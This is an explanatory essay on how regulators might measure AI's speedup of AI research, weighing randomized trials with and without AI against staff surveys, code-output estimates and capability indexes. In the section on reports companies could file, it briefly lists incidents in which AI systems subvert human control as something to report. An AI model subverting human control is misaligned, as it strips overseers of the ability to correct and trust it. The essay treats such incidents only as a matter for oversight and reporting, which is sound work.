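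If every company ran the same trial on a fixed schedule, such as every six months, the results could show whether AI's effect was growing and where it was largest. Within each trial, both arms would work in the same months with the same computing power, so growth in computing power would not be mistaken for an effect of AI. Comparisons across trials would mean little, though, unless the trials were alike in many ways.

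Companies would first have to measure the same thing. Redwood Research defines "4x" in terms of working hours, but also gives other possible meanings. It might mean that the company would be equally well off without AI if it had four times as many staff, or that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. A trial that times tasks comes closest to this last meaning, which can give a much larger number than the others if people use AI for work they would not otherwise have done.

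The mix of tasks matters just as much. Two companies could use the same AI, which makes coding three times as fast and all other work 1.2 times as fast, and still report different speedups. A company would report a speedup of 2.3 if coding made up 80% of the hours that the tasks in its trial would take without AI, and 1.6 if coding made up 40%.

A regulator could prevent this by fixing the proportion of each kind of research work. OpenAI has already classified its researchers' use of agents with a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, which divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. But a fixed mix would go out of date as the work changed.

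The trials would also need rules about the AI and how much of it researchers use. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends keeping the model version fixed during a trial. Even with the same model, a company that set a low spending limit for its trial would find a smaller gain than one that set no limit. By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. The control arm would need the same tools at every company, and the protocol would have to specify how to count the hours of someone supervising four agents, each on a different task.

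*Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that trial results could be difficult to compare over time because participants differ in skill and human performance is less reproducible than that of AI. Bringing back the same people each time would not solve this, since they would get better at using AI and might get worse at working without it. Randomly selecting participants from the same job levels each time would help, as long as the jobs stayed roughly the same.

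Finally, everyone would have to analyse the data in the same way and commit to the method beforehand. *Principles and Guidelines* requires new claims about cause and effect to rest on results so strong that chance alone would produce them less than once in 200 trials. Small companies might struggle to meet such a strict standard.

Sending the same outsiders into rival companies has some precedent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents they used internally. The companies took part by choice, and METR was not measuring productivity. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to host outside auditors or supervisors, and compare this to the US nuclear regulator's use of resident inspectors. In a trial, such outsiders could draw the names, assign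 the tasks and keep the recordings.

Even then, trends within one company would be more reliable than a ranking of several companies. A company's codebase, job levels and working habits change from one half-year to the next, but usually by less than they differ from its rivals'. The trend may be enough for a regulator that wants to know whether research is speeding up.

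## The case against, and what critics would measure instead

Nobody seems to have published a criticism of required trials, probably because nobody has fully proposed them. But researchers who have tried to measure AI R&D automation tend to prioritize other measures, and their reasons together make a serious objection.

Suppose a regulator orders a trial and everything goes well. After several months, the company reports that AI makes its researchers three times as fast, with a narrow confidence interval. The regulator wants to know whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's research as a whole. Kwa uses a rough formula for this, suggested by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

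R = L^0.55 × C^0.45

R is the speedup of the research as a whole, L is the speedup of the researchers, and C is the growth in computing power. With L at 3 and computing power unchanged, R is 1.83. But nobody knows the exponent on L precisely, and R would be 2.16 if it were 0.7 and 1.55 if it were 0.4. Even a perfect trial would therefore leave the regulator unsure whether the company's R had passed 2, and this generously assumes that the tasks in the trial represented everything researchers do.

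The trial might also use up many hours of scarce researchers' time and still fail. METR has more experience with such trials than anyone, yet Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) judged in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data from its second trial gave an unreliable signal. A regulator could wait a year and learn very little. The company would already have records of its models' scores, its spending and its staff's time, some of which bear more directly on how fast it is progressing.

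### Reports that companies could file now

Chan and colleagues rate trials as moderately feasible, but they recommend that governments collect other data through confidential reporting, perhaps published only as industry-wide totals. The four most promising candidates are companies' use of AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems subvert human control, how companies divide computing power among activities, and the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of staff.

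The first two concern oversight, which a productivity trial hardly measures. Chan and colleagues worry about the gap between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. AI could widen the gap by producing more code than people can review, or narrow it by helping them find mistakes. A researcher who finished her tasks twice as fast because she had stopped reading the AI's code would look like a success in a trial, at least until the mistakes surfaced.

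Critics also want to know whether AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up work on making models more capable. A trial that included both kinds of task could measure this. But critics consider staff surveys and tests of AI on research tasks the most straightforward ways to find out, and say trials would take significantly more effort.

A company could report all four of the recommended figures without changing how anyone works, but none of them would show how much AI speeds up research. Spending on chips might rise faster than spending on salaries because AI is doing more of the work, or because the company is training a bigger model. Chan and colleagues accept that no single measure tracks automation perfectly and recommend using several together. This helps when the measures have different weaknesses, but one large purchase of chips could change both the spending figure and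 the computing figure, and neither would show why.

### Better questions for staff

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. Unlike the researchers behind earlier surveys, METR asked separately about AI's effect on the speed of their work and on its value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data in an hour instead of a week, but if the dashboard hardly matters to her project, her work has become only slightly more valuable.

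The survey's median respondent reported a speed uplift of 3x, while the medians for the three questions about value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR thinks value is closer than speed to what matters for AI R&D, which is how much more each employee contributes to progress. This counts in the survey's favour, because a trial that times listed tasks doesn't measure value.

METR also used the survey to check people's answers against each other. Respondents estimated how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and how many copies of themselves, all working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The second number should be larger, since several people cannot divide up a job perfectly, but METR did not clearly find this. A third question, about the fraction of the value that respondents could have produced without AI, should have given nearly the same result as the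 first, but the two differed noticeably.

METR had other reasons to doubt the size of the gains. Its own employees reported the lowest value uplift of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, so they may have corrected, or overcorrected, for the usual optimism. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

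Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so those who did may be unusual. A regulator could largely solve that problem by having companies survey all their research staff. It could also follow METR's advice to ask managers or productivity researchers, who may have a less biased view of what AI adds. But they too would be guessing how much the staff would have produced without AI.

METR tried to get around this by asking what people would give up to keep their tools. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary for a month of access. That seems consistent with a large gain in value, but METR calls the evidence weak because it had to use an AI model to estimate salaries, and some people named sums larger than their estimated pay.

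### Working backwards from code

Companies can count code without asking anyone's opinion, and Kwa used Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output to estimate an uplift of about 2.8. His formula assumes a particular answer to how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and writing, so he also tried a more general model that let this vary. The estimate stayed close to 2.8. If code and other work strongly depend on each other, researchers would produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding far faster, about 23 times as fast in one of his cases, and they would then spend just 17% of their time coding. If code is a good substitute for other work, they would spend most of the day coding, so a much smaller speedup per hour could produce the same eightfold rise.

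That stability is partly luck, because the two effects cancel best when code output has risen about 7.4 times, which is close to Anthropic's figure. If code output grew to twenty or thirty times its old level, the estimate would depend much more on whether code can replace other work. The method might therefore become less reliable as automation became more important.

Other assumptions already matter a great deal. The table gives Kwa's results and those of two simple variations on his formula, in which coding takes 30% or 70% of researchers' time.

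| Assumptions about the eightfold rise in code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|
| Coding took half of researchers' time, and all code is equally useful | 2.83 |
| The same, but AI also makes other work 1.3 times as fast | 3.22 |
| AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code | 2.33 to 2.66 |
| The same, and AI makes code 1.83 times as wordy | 1.84 to 2.08 |
| Coding took 30% of researchers' time, and all code is equally useful | 1.87 |
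| Coding took 70% of researchers' time, and all code is equally useful | 4.29 |

Kwa chose a half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, so this estimate also depends partly on opinion. Correcting for wordiness reduces the eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that, because most of the growth came after AI was already writing most of the code. Output rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter, and then to eight times.

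People may also use AI to write code that works but is barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have produced, for example, a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, which nobody would have made by hand. A trial that recorded only hours would not measure how useful such code is, so somebody would have to judge the results.

### Measuring progress itself

METR's assessment of Anthropic largely avoids these problems by starting from how quickly the company's models improved. METR mainly used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests into one measure of capability. It compared the rate at which scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 until then. Its main estimate was that they had risen 1.9 times as fast in the later period, which is equivalent to almost two years of progress at the old rate in one year. The assessment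 took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny.

This is much closer to what a regulator wants to know than how long it takes to fix a data loader. The assessment also took less than three months, and nobody had to give up AI. Most of its weaknesses concern how well the index tracks capability and how much of the acceleration came from AI.

METR itself would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Its estimate dropped when it included other companies' models, and it offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make its acceleration look too large, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. Anthropic's models are also reaching the maximum score on many of the tests, which makes further progress harder to measure.

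People outside the company would also find it hard to repeat the exercise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had hardly sped up, apart from one jump. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The case for acceleration became much clearer once METR added models that Anthropic had not released. METR saw far more than the public did, but Anthropic kept key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress out of the published version. According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions protect information that could speed up other developers.

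Conclusions can depend on whether the evidence is public or private. Brinsa reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report said only that the gain on one leading indicator was less than two, while METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

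METR's independence also had limits. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that criticizing a company's redactions could affect METR's own future access.

A law could fix much of this by giving a regulator or its auditors access to the full evidence, even if the public still saw only part of it. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic. A government with the power to order a trial could presumably also obtain the power to read a company's records, so a defender of trials can't simply object that the evidence is secret.

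But full access would not settle what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. An index of test scores can show whether progress has doubled, but even a company with excellent records may struggle to tell whether AI was the cause.

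### Trials as a check on the other measures

A trial provides evidence about cause that the other measures lack. Cotra's estimate of what it would take for AI to double Anthropic's overall progress illustrates how that could be useful. Progress comes from better methods and from computing power for training. Because that computing power isn't growing any faster, she estimates that methods have to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research speeds up, so she thinks the increase in labour may need to be about tenfold by now.

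Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times, which fits her estimate surprisingly well. Kwa's figure of about 3.5 is much lower, but he doesn't make the same allowances for training compute and for ideas running out. If a trial on a broad set of research tasks found that AI made people only twice as fast, it would be hard to believe under either calculation that AI had doubled progress, unless most of its value came from work the trial left out. A tenfold speedup would make METR's view that AI caused most of the acceleration much easier to accept. The trial would not need to be very precise to distinguish between these two results.

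Trials could also calibrate surveys. Suppose forty researchers take part in a trial and then estimate how much faster AI made them. If they estimate a fourfold speedup and the trial measures a twofold one, they overestimated by a factor of two. The company could then ask the rest of its researchers the same question about similar work and halve their answers. This would cost far less than putting everyone through a trial.

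It is unclear whether the correction would be reliable. METR knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that compared a survey with a field experiment using the same people and the same measure of productivity. People at an AI company might make a different error in their survey answers, and the error might shrink after they see the result of their first trial. A second trial would show whether the correction had changed. If it had, the surveys taken between the two trials would be less trustworthy.

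Kwa's correction for wordiness is already a calibration of this kind, but it uses data from only ten developers in the 2025 trial, those who had finished tasks both with and without AI. A new, larger trial could update the correction and make it more precise, and researchers could compare what the code did as well as how long it was. These comparisons would be easier if everyone worked on the same task, because differences between tasks could not then explain why some people wrote more code.

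METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a cheaper design that might help. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. If staff surveys showed no difference between the same two models, a regulator would have reason to distrust the surveys. But the trial had no group working without AI, so a regulator could use it to calibrate only survey estimates of the change from one model to the next. It also used a single task with an easily measured result, and AI may help less with other research.

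One of METR's ideas for improving its survey would come close to a trial of AI against no AI. METR suggests asking people how much they would need to be paid to lose their AI tools for a month, then actually taking the tools away with some probability, which would give people a reason to answer carefully. If chance alone decided who lost access, the company could also compare what the two groups achieved that month, including work nobody had planned. A trial of listed tasks cannot provide that measure of value, though a month is short for judging research and somebody would still have to decide what the work was worth.

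Calibration would answer the complaint about cost better than the complaint about relevance. A regulator could collect surveys and test scores every few months and order a trial only occasionally, but it would still need a model like Kwa's or Cotra's to infer faster progress from faster researchers. If it ordered trials only when the cheaper measures pointed to a large speedup, a company that wanted to avoid a trial would have a reason to keep those measures low, and companies produce many of them themselves. Holding trials on a fixed schedule or on random dates would remove that incentive.

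## Whether a group working without AI can still be formed

Companies once formed control groups by giving a new tool to only some of their staff. *Dear Diary* (2024) describes a trial with more than 200 engineers at a large software organization, in which a randomly chosen group got GitHub Copilot for three weeks and the others carried on as before. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) cites three field experiments with 4,867 developers in all, in which access to an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. Nobody in the control group of such a trial loses anything, whereas a control group at an AI company today would have to give up a tool that its members use all day.

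### METR's second trial

METR (2026) ran into this problem in a second trial, begun in August 2025. Ten of the original sixteen developers returned, and METR recruited 47 more from a wider range of projects, some of them small and new. The trial produced data on more than 800 tasks in 143 codebases. Developers again listed each task before it was randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

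With AI allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group. The new recruits' smaller gain is odd, since METR had thought AI might help most on small new projects. The intervals overlap so much that the difference between the groups could be due to chance, but METR also had reason to think that both estimates of the time saved were too low.

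In its second trial, METR formed a control group and collected more than three times as many tasks as in the first. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* therefore exaggerated in reporting that METR could not repeat its study because developers refused to take part. However, the developers and tasks in the trial were no longer typical, so METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable".

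More developers than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even when METR paid them to work on tasks they had chosen themselves. One developer from the first trial was torn between wanting to help and liking AI too much. The trial was therefore missing the people who expected the most from AI. The lower pay must have put some people off too. Based on interviews and surveys, METR thinks developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more than the lower pay, but it cut the pay as the tools improved, so the trial itself cannot separate the two effects.

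### The missing tasks

Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had left some tasks off their lists so as not to risk having to work on them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared doing too much work without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

To see how this affects the result, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save one hour on each of five tasks and eight hours on each of the other five.

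1. If she submits all ten, tasks take 5.5 hours on average with AI, and the trial shows a saving of 45%.
2. If she holds back three of the tasks on which AI saves eight hours, the average with AI for the remaining seven is 7 hours, and the saving is 30%.
3. If she holds back all five, the average is 9 hours and the saving is 10%.

Randomization still works in each case, because the tasks she submits are equally likely to be assigned to either arm. But the result applies only to tasks she was willing to do without AI.

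Developers were already holding tasks back in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a programmer who works on the website LessWrong describes leaving out tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The programmer also left out large, open-ended projects because they were hard to define as tasks, although AI might have helped more with those. Some of the 19% slowdown METR measured could therefore reflect which tasks people submitted.

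Unfinished tasks cause a different problem, because people abandon them after learning which arm they are in. Some developers in the second trial were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of the no-AI tasks. Suppose the tasks in the control arm would take 4, 6 and 20 hours, an average of 10, and similar tasks take 3, 4 and 8 hours with AI, an average of 5. If the developer abandons the 20-hour task, the control average also falls to 5 hours, and AI appears to save no time. METR's use of forecasts would correct part of this error, because the forecasts would show that the control arm was left with easier tasks. The forecasts would not help if the developer abandoned a task because it was harder than she had expected.

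METR also had trouble measuring how long tasks took with AI. A developer might start agents on three tasks at one o'clock, move between them, and finish all three at four. She could record three hours for each task, because each was open the whole time, or one hour for each, because she divided her attention equally. The first method makes tasks done with AI appear to take three times as long as the second does. Some developers told METR they found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran.

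METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on how much AI sped these developers up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent analysis of the published data, explored how much the missing tasks and developers might matter. AI reduced the time by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. If the difference between the last two figures is real, developers have some idea of where AI helps, and AI would probably have saved more time on the tasks they held back.

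The developer with the largest estimated gain was 25% faster. TFD assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing and assigned them effects from the high end of the data, which gave an overall speedup of 20%. TFD calls this a rough exercise, not a best guess. It reports no confidence intervals, and it chose the one-hour cut-off partly because that produced a larger contrast. Half may also be too high a share, since METR thinks only a minority of developers and tasks were affected. But the exercise uses only effects seen on tasks that people agreed to risk doing without AI. The 20% estimate could be far too low if the missing tasks resemble the one that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, a saving of 90%.

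The opposite selection effect occurs when researchers look only at work that people have chosen to do with AI. METR (2026) analysed transcripts of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. It estimated that they finished those tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without it. The researcher who did the analysis thinks the staff's true productivity gain was substantially lower. The truth probably lies between the two kinds of estimate, which is a very wide range.

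### What a legal requirement could fix

If the law required a trial, an AI company could assign its researchers to it, so they could not decline to join. If somebody else chose the tasks, for example from the team's existing plans, the researchers also could not hold any back. These two changes would deal with METR's main reasons for distrusting its second trial.

Removing AI from people who have not volunteered can produce useful data. Italian programmers had no say when Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares them with programmers in France and Portugal, using the GitHub activity of 88,022 people, and finds that restoring access increased knowledge sharing by 9.6%. But the country that lost access was not chosen at random, and Italians could look for other AI tools. A company that assigned its own staff at random and controlled their software would largely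 avoid these problems.

Researchers could still work more slowly or less carefully in one arm. Some developers in METR's second trial said the quality of their work differed between arms, for instance in how many tests they wrote. A company could have reviewers check the finished work without telling them which arm it came from, though the reviewers might recognise AI-written code.

Researchers could also resign. Few would leave over one afternoon without AI, but more might leave over several months, particularly those whose jobs now consist of directing agents. Kwa's best guess is that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. If that is right, a researcher would lose 60% of her output while she worked without it. She would fall behind her colleagues and might worry about her next promotion. If the people who rely on AI most left, or managers excused them because they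 threatened to leave, the trial would have the same bias as one made up of volunteers. A rule that applied to every major AI company would at least stop researchers from escaping the trial by moving to another of those companies.

### When the control group uses AI anyway

People required to take part in a trial can still break its rules. Trial designers usually handle this with *analysis by assigned arm*, which counts each task in the arm it was randomly assigned to, whatever the person then did. For example, a no-AI task on which someone secretly used AI stays in the no-AI arm.

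Moving or deleting the task would usually be worse than leaving it in the control arm, because people are most likely to cheat on tasks that are slow by hand. If the analyst deletes those tasks, the control arm is left with quick ones, just as it is when people abandon hard tasks. If she moves them to the AI arm, that arm gets more than its share of hard tasks. Keeping every task in its randomly assigned arm preserves the fair comparison but shrinks the measured effect. The table shows by how much if every task takes ten hours without AI and five with it.

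| Share of no-AI tasks done with AI | Average time in the no-AI arm | Average time in the AI arm | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 5 hours | 50% |
| 20% | 9 hours | 5 hours | 44% |
| 50% | 7.5 hours | 5 hours | 33% |
| 80% | 6 hours | 5 hours | 17% |

An analyst who knows how often people broke the rule can correct for it. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026), a comparison of Java projects that was not a randomized trial, uses the formula

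true effect ≈ observed effect ÷ (1 − c)

where c is the share of the control group that used AI. In the second row of the table, the arms differ by four hours and c is 0.2, so the corrected difference is five hours, which is right.

If some people in the AI arm do not use AI, the analyst divides the estimated effect by the difference between the two arms' rates of use. In METR's first trial, Becker and colleagues found from labelled recordings that people used AI on about 84% of the tasks that allowed it and 6% of those that did not. Dividing by this gap of 78 percentage points, on the logarithmic scale METR used, raises the estimated slowdown from 19%, which is the effect of being allowed to use AI, to about 25%, which is the effect of using it.

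The correction is less useful when people cheat on the tasks where AI helps most. Take the developer with ten tasks again, and suppose that she must submit them all but secretly uses AI whenever it would save her eight hours. The no-AI arm then averages 6 hours and the AI arm 5.5. She cheats on half of the no-AI tasks, so the correction doubles the half-hour difference to one hour, or 10% of the time a task takes by hand. The trial would have given the same result if she had held those five tasks back, so requiring her to submit them adds no information about how much AI helps with them.

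The correction also magnifies error. If people use AI on 80% of the no-AI tasks, the analyst has to multiply the observed difference by five, which makes its confidence interval five times as wide. A result near zero could then mean that AI has little effect or that hardly anyone worked without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends checking that the treatment group used AI and the control group did not. A regulator would need that check to interpret the result, and a high rate of cheating would also show how reluctant researchers had become to work without AI. The check would not detect whether the control group relied on code that colleagues had written with AI.

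### Forgetting how to work without AI

Even people who follow the rules and try hard may have become worse at working without AI, as Nate Rush of METR warned after the first trial. Suppose a researcher used to do a kind of task in six hours without AI but now needs nine, and with AI she needs three. A trial would show a threefold speedup, although AI has made her only twice as fast as she used to be.

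The right number depends on what the regulator wants to know. The answer is 3 if it wants to know how much research would slow down were the company to lose its AI tomorrow, because her lost skill would add to the slowdown. If it wants to know how much faster research is now than before AI, the answer is 2. Anthropic's own threshold compares progress with the pace before AI contributed much, so lost skill would make the trial's result too high for that purpose.

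It is unclear how much skill people lose by using AI. The best-known evidence from working professionals is a colonoscopy study reviewed in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). After their clinics began using AI, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. But the study included only nineteen doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of performance did not clearly fall.

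Experiments have mostly tested people straight after they use AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that, among 354 people working on fractions, those given AI help did worse once they lost it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later did worse without it. Cruces and colleagues found no such decline among 1,174 adults in Argentina who worked on a business problem. People who had used AI did at least as well as the others on a follow-up without it, and the less educated ones did slightly better.

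In the experiment closest to the work of an AI company, 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar code library. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), those who learned with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it. This shows that they learned less, not that they forgot what they already knew. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that results like these do not establish lasting loss of skill. For a trial, though, learning less may matter as much as forgetting. A researcher hired in 2026 may never have done her job without AI, so the company would have no earlier unassisted work to compare with her work in the control arm.

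A company could give everyone a few days of practice without AI before the trial began. That would help people who were merely rusty, but it would lengthen their time without AI. The regulator could also include some similar tasks in every trial and check whether the times without AI rose from year to year. If those times rose, the regulator would know that part of any increase in the measured speedup came from people working more slowly without AI.

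### Shorter sessions, or whole people

METR has suggested several ways to redesign its trial. One is to give everyone the same set task, but two others let people keep doing their own work. The first of these is to run shorter, more intense trials, possibly with higher pay. People who would refuse to go a few months without AI might accept a few days, and closer supervision would make it harder to cheat or abandon tasks. METR helped to sponsor *Man vs. Machine*, a coding contest in San Francisco where the organizers planned to make a randomly chosen half of the teams build without AI, according to the event's page. But people who sign up for a contest probably mind working without AI less than researchers with their own projects to finish.

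Higher pay would help recruit developers to work without AI, but only up to a point. *A shockingly high number of developers say they would pick unlimited AI* (Hale, 2026) reports that many developers would rather have unlimited AI access than a 10% raise. These developers might still accept a bonus for working a few days without AI. The company would have to pay the bonus in both arms, so that they differed only in AI access.

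Short sessions also make tasks easy to postpone. A researcher who has to work without AI until Friday can leave the tasks that are painful without it until Monday. Sessions of a few days would also leave out projects that take weeks, where agents might help most or their mistakes might take longest to emerge.

METR's other suggestion is to randomize people rather than tasks, so that each participant uses AI for all their tasks or for none. Participants would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, since AI use would no longer be assigned task by task. But METR notes that more people would refuse to join, because they might have to do all their tasks without AI, and that the result would be less precise for the same number of participants.

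The first drawback matters less to an employer than to METR, because an employer can assign people to the trial. This design might therefore suit a legal requirement better than a trial of volunteers, especially if people worked without AI for only a week or two. But people in the no-AI group could still choose easier work once they knew their group, and then the two groups' times would not be comparable. To prevent this, the company would have to fix each person's tasks before randomly assigning the groups, and then make sure people kept to those tasks.

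## Who chooses the tasks, and what they represent

Coding tasks are the easiest to use in a trial, because a researcher can record how many hours the code took, and the job ends when the code passes its tests and a reviewer accepts it. Other stages of AI research suit a trial less well. A researcher can plan an experiment in an afternoon, but nobody knows whether the plan was good until someone runs the experiment. Starting a training run may take minutes, but a large one can need attention on and off for weeks, with what Chan and colleagues call "on-the-fly interventions". In analysis, interpreting a chart has no clear endpoint, though drawing one does.

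Ideas are harder still to include in a trial, because a researcher may spend a month on a problem and not learn for another year whether her idea was good. A trial could include part of this work by showing researchers two ideas that the company had already tested and asking them to predict which had done better. This would test how well they judge ideas, but not how well they come up with them. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems made similar predictions and sometimes beat human experts.

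AI probably helps most with the tasks that are easiest to time. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) interviewed AI researchers, who thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested leading models on some of Epoch AI's regular work and found that they did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. A trial that included only tasks with a clear end would therefore tend to overstate how much AI speeds up research as a whole.

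### Three sources of tasks

In METR's trials, developers listed their own tasks. This keeps the work realistic, since researchers know best what they are about to do. But developers told METR that they withheld some tasks, and different people's lists are hard to compare.

A researcher could distort the result without leaving out any work, because, as METR (2026) notes, there is no standard way to divide work into tasks. METR's 2025 analysis averaged logarithms, which gives every task equal weight regardless of length. Suppose AI makes a researcher's ten-hour coding job 5 times as fast and her ten hours of judgement work 1.1 times as fast. If she lists each as one task, this kind of analysis gives an average speedup of about 2.3. If she splits the coding into ten tasks and leaves the judgement work as one, it gives about 4.4. METR limited this problem by asking for tasks of two hours or less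 where possible, but judgement work is harder to split up than code.

A regulator could instead have someone draw tasks at random from the company's work queue, the list of open jobs that software teams often keep. The tasks would be just as real, and researchers could not pick their own. Longer jobs would need a higher chance of being drawn, or a hundred ten-minute fixes would crowd out a month-long project. The draw would also miss work that never enters the queue. Few people open a ticket for deciding which problem to tackle next, and a team may hand a bug straight to an AI agent. A regulator could compare one company's results over time if its teams kept using the queue in the same way, but comparing companies would be harder.

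Results would be easiest to compare if an outside body gave every company the same standard set of tasks. Some of the trial specialists whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed favoured shared task libraries, partly because organisations could split the cost. They suggested asking experts beforehand how well each task represents the real work. But Paskov and colleagues warn that standard sets may lead researchers to settle for what they can measure instead of what matters.

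The outside body would also need to know what tasks AI researchers do. Economists often use O\*NET, a US database of the tasks in each occupation. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* is a first attempt at a similar list for AI research, with more than sixty tasks in six categories. Epoch AI based it on published work and brainstorming, and asked readers to report anything it had missed. Interviews might uncover more tasks. In *TaskNet*, Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026) built task lists by interviewing workers. They spoke to 132 people in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O\*NET, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*.

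Even with a complete list, people would disagree about which tasks belong in the set. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe a test of AI models with 206 tasks in eleven fields, including AI self-improvement. They chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most, and think it a mistake to choose by share of the economy or from O\*NET. That makes sense for tracking the best models, but a productivity trial that chose tasks the same way would overstate the average gain. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from Epoch AI's test because a model could now usually do it acceptably. A trial that dropped tasks for that reason would leave out the work that AI had sped up most, and could understate the average gain.

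Companies could also prepare for a standard set of tasks. Chan and colleagues warn that test tasks from public sources can leak into a model's training data, in which case people in the AI arm might use a model that had already seen the answers. Keeping the tasks secret until the trial began would help. But outsiders cannot easily write tasks that depend on a company's private code, so much of the company's ordinary work would be missing from the set.

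As a compromise, the regulator could fix the mix of task categories, and an outsider could draw real tasks at random from each one. These tasks would be more realistic than a standard set, and the results would be easier to compare than results from researchers' own lists.

### Which mix of work

The mix of tasks matters even within one company, because AI changes how much of each task its researchers do. Suppose AI makes routine coding 5 times as fast and judgement work 1.1 times as fast. In response, a researcher who spent ten hours on each before AI now does four times as much coding and the same amount of judgement work.

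| Mix of tasks | Time without AI | Time with AI | Speed uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI: 10 hours of coding, 10 of judgement | 20 hours | 2 + 9.1 = 11.1 hours | 1.8x |
| After AI: 40 hours of coding, 10 of judgement | 50 hours | 8 + 9.1 = 17.1 hours | 2.9x |

The AI and the researcher are the same in both rows, and both figures are correct. The first is how much faster she could do her old work, and the second is how much longer her current work would take without AI, including work she would never have attempted without it.

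What a regulator mostly wants to know is neither of these but her value uplift, the gain in the worth of everything she gets done. METR argues that it normally lies between the other two:

uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ uplift on new tasks

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves this for someone who divides her time as well as possible, provided that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. In the example, she could use AI to do 1.8 times as much of her old mix of tasks in the same hours. If she chooses a new mix instead, it must be worth at least that much to her, so her value uplift is at least 1.8. Before AI, she could have done only 1/2.9 as much of the new mix in the same hours. She preferred her old mix, so it must have been worth at least 1/2.9 of what she produces now, which means her value uplift is at most 2.9.

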